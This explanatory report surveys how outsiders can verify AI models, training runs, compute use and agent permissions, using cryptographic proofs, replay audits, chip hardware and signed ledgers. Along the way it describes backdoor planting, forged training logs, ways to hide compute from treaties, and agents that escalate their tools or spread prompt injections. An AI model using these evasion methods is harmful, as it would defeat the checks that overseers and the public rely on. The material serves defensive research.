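2. The hospital replies with a random number, which picks a path through the network. The path starts at one output value, moves to a random value that fed into it, and continues back to the input.
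3. The provider reveals the values and weights needed to recalculate each point on the path, along with hashes that show they belong to the two commitments.
4. The hospital recalculates each point and rejects the answer if any result doesn't match.

The order matters because a provider that knew the path in advance would only need to make that path look right.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking one random value anywhere in the trace. Their experiments showed that two similar models often differ very little in the early layers, so the wrong model would usually pass a single check there. The average difference between the chat version of Llama 2 7B and its base model rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A path always includes the late layers and also ties the answer to the hospital's actual prompt.

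On the same model and an ordinary gaming GPU, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer, while committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, about 67,000 times less. The commitment method was also faster to verify (12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM), but its proof was larger (3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB).

The provider gets this speed by proving much less. The formal guarantee covers a provider that runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's trace. It also assumes that models with clearly different answers have clearly different traces, and that a random path reveals the difference. Anchuri and colleagues support both assumptions with experiments, but their test with language models compared a chat model with its base version. A provider that wants to cut costs might serve a compressed copy of the right model, whose trace could be much closer to the original's.

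A more determined provider could try to invent a trace. The researchers tried several ways of doing this, including adjusting the values step by step to fit the real weights. In the test of that method, none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing, though they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

If a provider alters one of the N values in a layer, a random path has only a 1/N chance of catching the change. For a layer with 4,096 values, the hospital would need about 12,000 random paths for a 95% chance of catching it. If each path needed its own 3.4 MB proof, the proofs for one answer would total about 40 GB.

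Anchuri and colleagues suggest using their method where a low chance of detection per answer is enough. A provider that routinely serves the wrong model will give many answers, so a large penalty could deter it even if the hospital rarely catches it. The threat of a penalty works better against a company trying to save money than against someone who wants to alter a single important answer. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights, which a provider that keeps its model secret may not accept.

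The hospital has another option if two providers run the same model and at least one of them is honest. When their answers differ, a referee compares their traces at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they diverge, and keeps halving until it finds the first step where they disagree. The referee then recalculates only that step. A trace with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The method requires two honest machines to produce the same values, which real hardware doesn't always do.

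*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) computes full cryptographic proofs for a sample of the model's layers. It tests this approach on models up to Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, though the 70B result comes from a single run. A check that covers 8 of the 80 layers will miss a change confined to one layer 90% of the time.

### Replaying a sample of answers

A replay check, in which an auditor reruns the provider's recorded prompts, needs no special proof system. The auditor does need the original settings and the model's weights, or at least a trustworthy service that runs the model. If the provider reruns the prompts on its own servers, it could use the same substitute model both times.

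Repeating every answer would double the cost, so the auditor checks a sample. Zhou, in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, derives a bound on what the auditor can conclude if every check passes. Suppose a fraction e of the provider's answers come from the wrong model, and a check always detects a wrong answer. One random check then passes with probability 1 − e. If the checks are independent, all n of them pass with probability

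(1 − e)^n.

The auditor chooses a small probability a, say 5%, and rules out any value of e that would have let the provider pass with a lower probability than that. The values that remain satisfy (1 − e)^n ≥ a, which gives

e ≤ 1 − a^(1/n).

With a = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound is about 3%. If the provider had been giving wrong answers more often than that, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of catching one.

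| Checks, all passed | Highest share of wrong answers (a = 0.05) | Highest share of wrong answers (a = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

When e is small, the bound is close to ln(1/a)/n, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many checks. Rare deviations are therefore hard to find. If 1 answer in 10,000 is wrong, the provider still passes all 1,000 checks about 90% of the time, and the auditor would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching it. At that rate, the provider could alter the few letters about one patient and give the hospital honest letters about everyone else all year.

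The bound also assumes that the auditor chooses answers at random from real use. If the auditor sends its own test prompts and the provider recognises them, the provider can use the right model for the tests and a cheaper one for everyone else. The auditor can avoid this by choosing answers from the records after the provider has given them. But the hospital must keep its own copies or hold signed ones, because the provider could otherwise alter the records before the auditor chooses.

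A check may also let a wrong answer through. If this happens with probability q, each check passes with probability 1 − e(1 − q), and the bound becomes (1 − a^(1/n)) / (1 − q). With q = 0.5, the 3% bound becomes 6%.

Honest answers can also fail a check. If 1% of honest answers don't match when the auditor repeats them, an honest provider has a 37% chance of passing all 100 checks. The auditor then has to allow some failures and run more checks to reach the same bound.

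### How well models reproduce their own answers

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, but a user can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero. Answers can still vary because computers round numbers, and the rounding may depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server handles at the same time. A small rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

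Zhou tested nine models from seven companies at temperature zero, repeating each prompt ten times. The score below measures how closely two answers match character by character, where 1 means they are identical.

| Model | Average match with its own earlier answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 |
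| Grok 4 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.17 |

Answers from different models matched at 0.11 on average, so even Kimi's answers resembled each other more than different models' answers generally did. But a single comparison is unreliable, which these averages don't show. At the study's best cut-off for this score, the share of genuine repeats that fail and the share of other models' answers that pass add up to 43%.

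Zhou also proposes a pass mark of 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The prose mark is below the 0.11 that different models reached on average, so it would probably let many substitutes through. The experiment's nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions should give 9,000 answers, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reports 5,400.

Some of the variation may come from the servers rather than the models, because Zhou reached all nine models through OpenRouter, which can send requests for the same open model to different hosting companies. Outputs match more often when the tester controls the setup. Zhou cites one study in which more than 98% of tokens matched under fixed settings, and another in which output was identical every time on a fixed type of GPU. To make replay checks useful, a provider could therefore record the hardware and software behind each answer and give the auditor the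 same setup.

Another of Zhou's experiments tested whether replay could catch a model fine-tuned to contain a backdoor. Replay detected about 99% of the substitutions with only ten prompts. But these were easy cases, because the altered models' answers had a match score of 0.06 with the originals', lower than the average for two unrelated models. Zhou acknowledges that more careful attacks could be harder to detect.

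Replay has a further limit when agents pass work to one another. If the hospital's agent summarises a text from an agent that nobody can check, replay can show that the summary came from the right model, but not where the text came from.

### What providers offered in 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is a survey of what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered their customers. It appeared in September 2026 and drew on company documents from May. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model, and found that fifteen already had some commercial basis. Most of the methods that would let an outsider verify which model produced an answer are among the other five.

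| What the customer gets | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Vertex AI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation for each answer | None documented | None documented | No, though Google rents out machines that support attestation | No, though Amazon rents out isolated machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the answer | No | No | No | No |
| Signed certificate linking prompt, model and answer | No | No | No | No |
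| Signature on the model's reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | Only on Anthropic's models |

When a customer sends a model's earlier reasoning back to continue a conversation, the provider uses the signatures in the last row to check that nobody has changed the reasoning. An outside auditor can't use them to confirm which weights the provider ran.

Ansari expects attestation for hosted models to take two or three years, mainly because providers would have to build existing hardware protection into their products. He thinks zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for each answer are roughly five to ten years away.

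The survey leaves out Microsoft's Azure because Azure's OpenAI service largely repackages OpenAI's own, but this excludes a relevant product, Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing service. According to Bicakci, that service runs a language model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Customers can check the hardware's report against that policy.

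Some of the survey's findings may now be out of date, so a hospital choosing a provider should check the current documentation. For example, OpenAI already planned to shut down its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, on 30 November 2026. Research on proofs has also advanced. The survey described the systems demonstrated by then as working on small models, but *Sable*'s proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model appeared two months later. Ansari's estimate for zero-knowledge proofs may therefore be too cautious, at least for audits that can wait for the result.

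## Checking how a model was trained and on which chips

Suppose the hospital pays a contractor to fine-tune its model on patients' letters. A hash can identify the file that comes back, and a proof can link later answers to that file, but neither shows how the contractor trained the model. The contractor may have skipped half the letters to save money, or added data of its own.

A verifier may want to know which data went into a training run, whether the developer followed the agreed procedure, how much computation the run took, and whether the developer trained anything else. The hospital cares mainly about the data and the procedure. A government that restricts the most powerful models cares more about the computation and other runs, because a developer could report one harmless run truthfully and hide another.

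### Replaying parts of a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and changes the weights so that the model fits them better. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, and commits to its records with a hash tree so that any later change to them can be detected. The verifier then picks some stretches between checkpoints and repeats only those.

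*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) used a similar idea to settle who trained a model, for example after a theft. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe the check as follows:

1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with a record of the examples and settings it used.
2. The verifier loads one checkpoint and repeats the next k steps on the same examples.
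3. The verifier compares its own result, W′, with the weights that the trainer saved at that point, W, and accepts them if d(W, W′) < δ.

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the largest distance the verifier will accept. As with replayed answers, the verifier needs some tolerance because even an honest run rarely repeats exactly. The verifier must set δ high enough for honest trainers to pass but low enough to leave forgers little room to cheat.

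Someone who has stolen a model wants to fake a training log using less computation than training the model would take. One early attack produced checkpoints so close together that every gap fell within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that the verifier could stop this attack by checking shorter stretches with a smaller δ. But they then built attacks that worked under many settings and took far less computation than earlier ones.

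One weakness of the original scheme was its rule for choosing what to check. To save work, the verifier repeated only the largest changes in each pass through the data, assuming that a forger would need large changes. An adversary who knew the rule could steer the verifier towards changes that would pass. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training behaves, and they suggest commitments as a promising direction.

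*SciCheck* (2026) takes that approach. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer puts its checkpoints in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then draws segments at random, using a number that didn't exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. This keeps the trainer from knowing in advance which segments will be checked. After the draw, the trainer can delete the segments that weren't drawn, which saves a lot of storage.

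Random checks of a training run can miss rare cheating. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 of them. A contractor who faked 100 segments would escape detection less than 1% of the time, but one who faked only 10 would escape about 60% of the time. This matters because a few training steps can do a lot of harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples was enough to compromise a model's safety training.

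A log that passes the check may also list the wrong data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that a forger can sometimes replace examples in the log with others that produce almost the same changes to the weights. A contractor could then train on letters it had no right to use and submit a log that lists other examples instead.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud aimed to prevent this kind of forgery in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which introduced the term "proof of training data". In their scheme, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed for the run. The verifier also checks how well a checkpoint fits the examples that supposedly came just before it. A model temporarily fits examples it has just seen unusually well, so if the checkpoint doesn't, the log is probably false. Their checks caught every attack on proof of learning known at the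 time, but this experimental result doesn't rule out new attacks.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

To replay a run, the verifier has to see the weights and the letters. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the contractor prove that it had followed the procedure while keeping both secret.

Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that it produced a single answer, because each training step involves running the model, working backwards through it to calculate changes to its weights, and applying them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 104 days.

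Training only an adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier, reduces the proving work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving per step for one size of adapter and 31 seconds for an adapter of twice the rank, which has roughly twice as many weights. A run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days to prove on one machine, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. The hospital might accept that delay for a model it updates once a year. Training a large model from scratch doesn't get the same reduction because it changes all of the weights.

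Liang and colleagues leave the training steps out of the proof altogether:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word.
2. The contractor commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the contractor.
4. The contractor proves what score the committed weights achieve on those texts.

Because the contractor commits before it sees the texts, it can't tune the model to them. The time needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer. The result is like a test score from PAL\*M, except that the auditor doesn't have to trust any hardware. With either method, a good score doesn't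 show which data the contractor used.

### ZKPROV and its honest authority

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to link a model to an approved dataset without proving each training step. An authority, which could be the hospital, puts the dataset in a hash tree and signs a description that includes the root. The provider fine-tunes a base model on the data and calculates two things for each layer:

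ΔW = W − W₀

B = ΔW · v

W₀ and W are the layer's weights before and after fine-tuning, so ΔW is the change. The provider multiplies each entry of ΔW by the matching entry in v, a list of random-looking numbers, and adds up the results. The sum, B, serves as a fingerprint of the change. With each answer, the provider proves that it holds a valid signature on the dataset's description, that it calculated ΔW and B correctly, and that the proof belongs to this particular prompt and answer.

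None of these statements covers the training itself. A provider could receive the signed dataset, fine-tune on something else, and calculate ΔW and B from the resulting weights, and the equations would still hold. The security theorem doesn't exclude this, because a proof counts as forged only if the authority never signed the description. ZKPROV therefore gives good evidence that a provider has an approved dataset, but much weaker evidence that the provider trained on it.

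Namazi and colleagues also assume that the authority is honest. If the authority signs a dataset full of false records, every check passes. The assumption may be reasonable when the hospital checks a contractor's work on its own letters, but it is less reasonable for a patient who suspects that the hospital itself chose its data badly.

The measured times are hard to interpret. On a laptop, the provider took 0.8 seconds to make a proof covering 8 layers and 1.5 seconds for 32. But a later comparison with other systems gives ZKPROV's proving time as 122 seconds, with no explanation for the difference. The paper also reports exactly the same times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, which looks like an error.

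Even a perfect proof of training covers only what happens after the training set is finished. Balan and colleagues note that developers usually filter and convert raw data first, and that current pipelines can't fully verify this stage. As of March 2025, they knew of no system that linked proofs all the way from the raw data to a model's answer.

### Backdoors that no test can find

The hospital can't safely replace these checks with an inspection of the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that inspection can miss a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change the model's output by slightly altering the input.

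Their simpler construction works for any classifier. The contractor adds a component that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input. If there is one, the component changes the output, and otherwise the model behaves as before. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is infeasible if secure signature schemes exist. But a tester who can read the weights might notice the extra component.

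The other construction works even against a tester who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks that contain a layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The contractor draws those numbers from a special distribution that looks like the normal one to anyone without a secret key. For one type of network, telling the two distributions apart would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this, because it would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have failed to solve efficiently despite decades of attempts.

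The theorem shows that backdoors of this kind can exist, not that any particular model has one. Its result for backdoors that stay hidden even when the weights are inspected doesn't cover modern language models, because nearly all of their weights are trained. Still, the theorem means nobody can promise a general test that finds every backdoor.

Verified training removes part of the problem. A proof that the contractor followed the agreed procedure would rule out the added signature checker, because the procedure doesn't include one. It would rule out the special random numbers only if it also covered how the contractor chose them, since the contractor in that construction does everything else honestly. The hospital and the contractor could solve this by generating the random numbers together.

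The proof wouldn't exclude a backdoor that comes from poisoned letters or one already in the base model, because the letters and the base model are both approved inputs. ZKPROV and zkLLMPoT wouldn't exclude any of these backdoors, because neither verifies the training steps.

### Accounting for the computation

A proof about one run can't show that the trainer did nothing else. To check that, a verifier needs to compare how much work the chips could have done with how much the trainer declared. This is called compute accounting.

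For example, an NVIDIA H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. In a month, 10,000 of these chips would perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer might show that its declared runs used 10²⁵ operations, which appears to account for all the computing its chips could have done. If the chips actually achieved 50% of their peak speed, and the estimate assumed less, the developer could have hidden about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a proposed treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so an error of this size could hide a banned run.

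A more direct method is for the chips to count their own operations and sign the total. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a verifier should know which chips worked together. Otherwise a developer could report one large run as many small ones. They suggest encrypting the connections between chips so that the hardware can show which chips belong to a cluster.

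The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary, because they were designed for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

A cloud company can also estimate what its customers are doing without seeing their data. Workload classification recognises AI training from signals such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95% accurate across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, for example by making training look like a weather simulation.

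### A guarantee processor and shared keys

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) is a proposal for stronger hardware. A second "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all instructions and data going in and out. It could count operations without double-counting, record hashes of the training data, and produce signed reports. Combined with compute accounting, these reports could support claims that a developer did not do something, such as train a particular kind of model. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

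FlexHEG's designers say they are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari points out that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much monitoring all the traffic would reduce speed. A rival design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. It has no single point of failure, but Ansari doubts that blocks so small could hold the circuits needed to resist physical attacks.

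The same hardware could require permission before training starts. In one version, a large run would need a licence signed by several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need two people to launch them. Suppose five governments each hold a key and the chips require three signatures. No government could then start a run alone or block one that the other four supported. The designers would have to decide who holds the keys, what happens when a signatory doesn't reply, and how much delay is acceptable. Ansari expects many states to object to any system that lets outsiders disable their chips.

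The table shows the state of each mechanism in 2026. It is based mainly on Ansari's April ratings, which follow the most cautious source where sources disagree.

| Mechanism | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing records and power meters | In use, but not designed to catch deliberate evasion |
| Workload classification | Works with cooperative clouds; untested against disguise |
| Replay of training segments | Research prototypes; no provably secure version |
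| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Research prototypes for small models and adapters |
| Operation counters in chips | Exist, but the chip's owner may be able to tamper with them |
| Signed, tamper-resistant counters | Proposal; no working prototype in the literature Ansari reviewed |
| FlexHEG | Early design |
| Training that needs several parties' keys | Proposal; no prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work had started in 2026, the mechanisms would have become widespread between about 2031 and 2034.

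### Six layers for international agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, considers how rival states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The states would have to confirm that declared runs are described accurately and follow the rules, that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The paper proposes six layers of verification.

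| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of what they run for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Secured computers replay parts of declared runs, while power meters help show whether the runs add up to the total | Researchers haven't solved how to detect code and data designed to fool the replay |
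| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed. They want several because the layers fail for different reasons. For example, a hidden flaw in a chip could falsify its records but wouldn't change the reading on a separate power meter, and an electrician might know about a secret data centre that has no sensors.

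If each layer caught a violation half the time and the layers were independent, all six together would catch it about 98% of the time. Real layers would not be fully independent. For example, a state that used a small, loyal team in a secret building would weaken all three personnel layers at once and keep its chips away from the sensors and taps.

The layers also differ in readiness. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They therefore recommend running pilot programmes and trying to break the designs before anyone relies on them in a treaty.

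### Chips that nobody has registered

All the technical layers depend on finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Smuggling adds to the problem. Gomes cites a US case from 2025 in which a network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips.

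Satellite images can often reveal a data centre with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all those below it. A facility with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and needs no distinctive cooling. If a state actively conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

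Proponents reply that the supply chain is easier to watch than the buildings. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement started. This is a strong argument about future production, but tracking new chips doesn't locate those already sold or smuggled.

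### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Developers can also avoid a threshold deliberately. Ansari describes a developer who trains a large teacher model, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, which makes it hard for regulators to track.

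A developer can also hide a training run by splitting it up. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which a developer could in theory spread across 58 runs of 10²² operations each, using different cloud companies. Distributed training makes this more practical. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can match the most advanced ones.

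Koopmanschap and Barten reply that monitoring still works on every chip inside the system, however low the threshold falls, although it costs more as more organisations need checking. Searching for hidden chips stops working as the threshold falls. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which matter more at lower thresholds. Ansari proposes to keep adjusting the thresholds and eventually supplement them with tests of what models can do. Those tests need access to the model, so they can't be used on one that a developer keeps secret.

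### Tampering by a state

Most of the hardware discussed so far protects a customer from a dishonest cloud company. In this section, the adversary owns the building, employs the technicians and can keep the chips for years. A state can use specialised laboratories to cut into a chip and rewire its circuits, in addition to the cheap physical attacks described earlier.

Ansari replies that a state might modify a few chips by hand, but that doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. He therefore thinks the hardware needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and to leave evidence when a state tampers with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in roughly this way. Its seals and cameras can't stop a government from diverting nuclear material, but they make it hard to do so unnoticed.

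The reply is weaker against a flaw added in the design or at the factory, because one change would affect every chip in a production run. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning samples of finished chips and comparing them with a published design, but list this as an unsolved research problem. They also propose small computing clusters that both sides guard together, so that neither has to trust the other's machines for the final analysis.

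Evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors can see it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear agreements sometimes do. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a violation. A state that expects no serious response has little reason to fear being caught.

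## Signed permissions for AI agents

Suppose the hospital gives its agent an ordinary certificate in January, when the agent can only search letters and draft replies. In March, the agent finds a web browser in a plugin marketplace and starts using it. The certificate remains valid because the key still belongs to the same agent, but the agent can now send text from patients' letters to any website.

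Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them discover new tools while they run. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou argues that existing security systems miss the resulting changes in what an agent can do because they treat a new tool like a new message. Zhou calls this problem silent capability escalation. Although a language model receives both tools and messages as text, tools determine what an agent can do, while messages influence what it chooses to do, so only a new tool should need fresh approval.

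Zhou proposes three requirements. An agent's certificate must cover its model and tools. Someone must be able to check that the agent ran the declared model, for example with the replay checks described earlier. The agent's dealings with people and other agents must leave a record that nobody can secretly alter.

### A certificate that covers the tools

Zhou's certificate extends the standard format with the agent's model and version, limits on what the agent may delegate, and a hash of its tool list. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, version, permissions and a hash of its code. The software puts the list into a standard order before hashing it, so the same tools always produce the same hash.

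When the agent asks for a password or another credential, a verifier does four things:

1. It checks the signatures from the agent's certificate back to an authority it trusts, and checks that permissions shrink at each step.
2. It hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
3. It checks that the agent's certificate allows access to credentials this sensitive.
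4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

The web browser changes the hash, so the hospital's agent would fail the comparison and lose access until someone approved a new certificate. A new conversation doesn't affect the hash.

Verifying the chain of certificates takes 97 microseconds in the basic version, or about 33 microseconds per signature. The other checks and the record-keeping bring the total to about 0.6 milliseconds per tool call, compared with the 50 to 500 milliseconds a call typically takes. A slower version takes 13.8 milliseconds but lets an agent prove that its certificate meets a condition, such as naming an approved model, without revealing the whole tool list to another company.

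If a tool's code is secret, Zhou hashes only its public description, so the supplier could change the code without changing the hash. If a tool runs arbitrary code, the certificate can show that the agent has the tool but not what the agent will run with it, even when the tool's own code is public. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) notes the same limit for signed descriptions of agents' add-ons.

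The verifier also needs a trustworthy source for the current tool list. In one of Zhou's demonstrations, a proxy between the agent and its tools can monitor the calls that pass through it. But in the privacy-preserving version, the agent hashes its own tools, so a compromised agent could submit the old list and keep using the browser.

Frequent updates create another difficulty. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. These would take negligible computing power, but a person who had to approve every change would have a lot to read. Zhou suggests entries that cover a range of versions, which would save work but also approve versions that nobody has examined.

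### Permissions that can only shrink

Agents often pass work to other agents. The hospital's agent might ask a sub-agent to find all letters about one patient, and the sub-agent should receive less access than the main agent has.

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, has an extension for delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that this extension can record who is acting for whom, but doesn't make the infrastructure reduce permissions with each delegation. A sub-agent could therefore end up with all the main agent's permissions.

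Several designs enforce the reduction with signed capability tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes these as documents that name the agent, the authority granting access, the resource, and the limits on its use. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the smaller token it passes on. The verifier then checks every signature in the chain and whether anyone has revoked the permission at any step. If the hospital revokes the main agent's token, the sub-agent's token stops working too.

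Zhou applies the same principle to four limits. A sub-agent can't use more sensitive credentials than its parent, make requests at a higher rate, or use models that its parent may not use. It must also be allowed fewer levels of delegation than its parent, so a parent that may delegate two levels down can create a sub-agent that may delegate only one.

These four limits don't include the tool list, so the rule as Zhou defines it wouldn't by itself stop an agent without a web browser from certifying a sub-agent that has one. *InterSAGE* (2026), a parallel design, comes closer to preventing this. A tool's provider checks that the permissions the tool needs fall within the agent's overall limit before granting the agent access.

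Even if permissions can only be narrowed as they are passed on, the first grant may be too broad. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses Macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. It acknowledges that Macaroons can't determine which permissions a request in ordinary language requires. If someone asks for "the latest on Mrs Jones", a person or a program must decide whether that means one letter, all her letters, or her test results as well. If the first token covers the whole archive, every later token can be narrower and still allow more access than the request requires.

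Zhou's verifier checks each agent separately, so two low-level agents can't pool their certificates to obtain a more sensitive credential. But it doesn't check what the agents tell each other, so a series of permitted steps can still result in a leak.

### A linked record of interactions

Zhou's ledger records each exchange between agents or people so that others can later see what happened. Each record includes the time, the sender and receiver, hashes of their certificates, and hashes of the input and output. Both parties sign it. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks its link to the next.

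The ledger stores hashes of the messages rather than the messages themselves, so any patients' letters they quote stay off it. During an investigation, the parties produce the original messages, and the investigator compares them with the hashes. Checking 100,000 records took 3.5 seconds in Zhou's test.

The links can show that someone removed a record from the middle, but not that an exchange never entered the ledger. Zhou's current version relies on a central operator, such as the hospital, to include every record and keep them in order. If even one record is missing, such as what the first agent sent to the second, an investigator can't trace anything the second agent produced back to the original request.

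### Do the three requirements stop all twelve attacks?

Zhou assumes an adversary who can intercept and forge network traffic, take over a limited number of agents, create new ones, change their tools, and tamper with records. The adversary can't break signatures or hashes, or compromise the people, organisations and certificate authorities above the agents, so an administrator who knowingly approves a malicious tool falls outside the threat model.

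*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* lists twelve attacks and claims that the three requirements together leave none undefended, while any two would leave a gap. The last column of the table below uses the paper's own labels.

| Attack | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silent escalation | An agent gains a tool without new approval | Prevented |
| Altered tool | A tool keeps its name and version but runs different code | Prevented |
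| Excessive delegation | An agent grants more access than it has | Prevented |
| Pooled credentials | Low-level agents try to combine their access | Prevented |
| Forged chain | Someone invents a line of certificates | Prevented |
| Excessive depth | Agents keep delegating beyond their limit | Prevented |
| Substituted model | An agent runs a model other than the declared one | Detected |
| Altered evidence | Someone changes a record after an incident | Detected |
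| Disputed blame | Agents disagree about which of them caused the harm | Resolved |
| Poisoned tool output | False or hostile text from a tool corrupts an answer | Traced |
| Spreading instruction | An injected instruction affects several agents in turn | Traced |
| Harmful output | An answer contains a link that steals data or deceives the reader | Detected |

Only six attacks are on the "prevented" list. "Traced" means that an investigator can use the ledger to find where hostile text entered after an attack has worked. Both traced attacks are forms of prompt injection. Zhou tested the tracing on 2,596 recorded attacks on an NVIDIA research assistant, all of which had succeeded against the unprotected assistant. The ledger would have helped to explain these attacks but would not have stopped them.

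The last row is also doubtful. Zhou expects a replay to produce a harmless answer, which would expose the harmful one as false. That should work if someone altered the answer after the model wrote it. But if the model added the link because of an instruction hidden in its input, an accurate replay would include that instruction and might well produce the same link.

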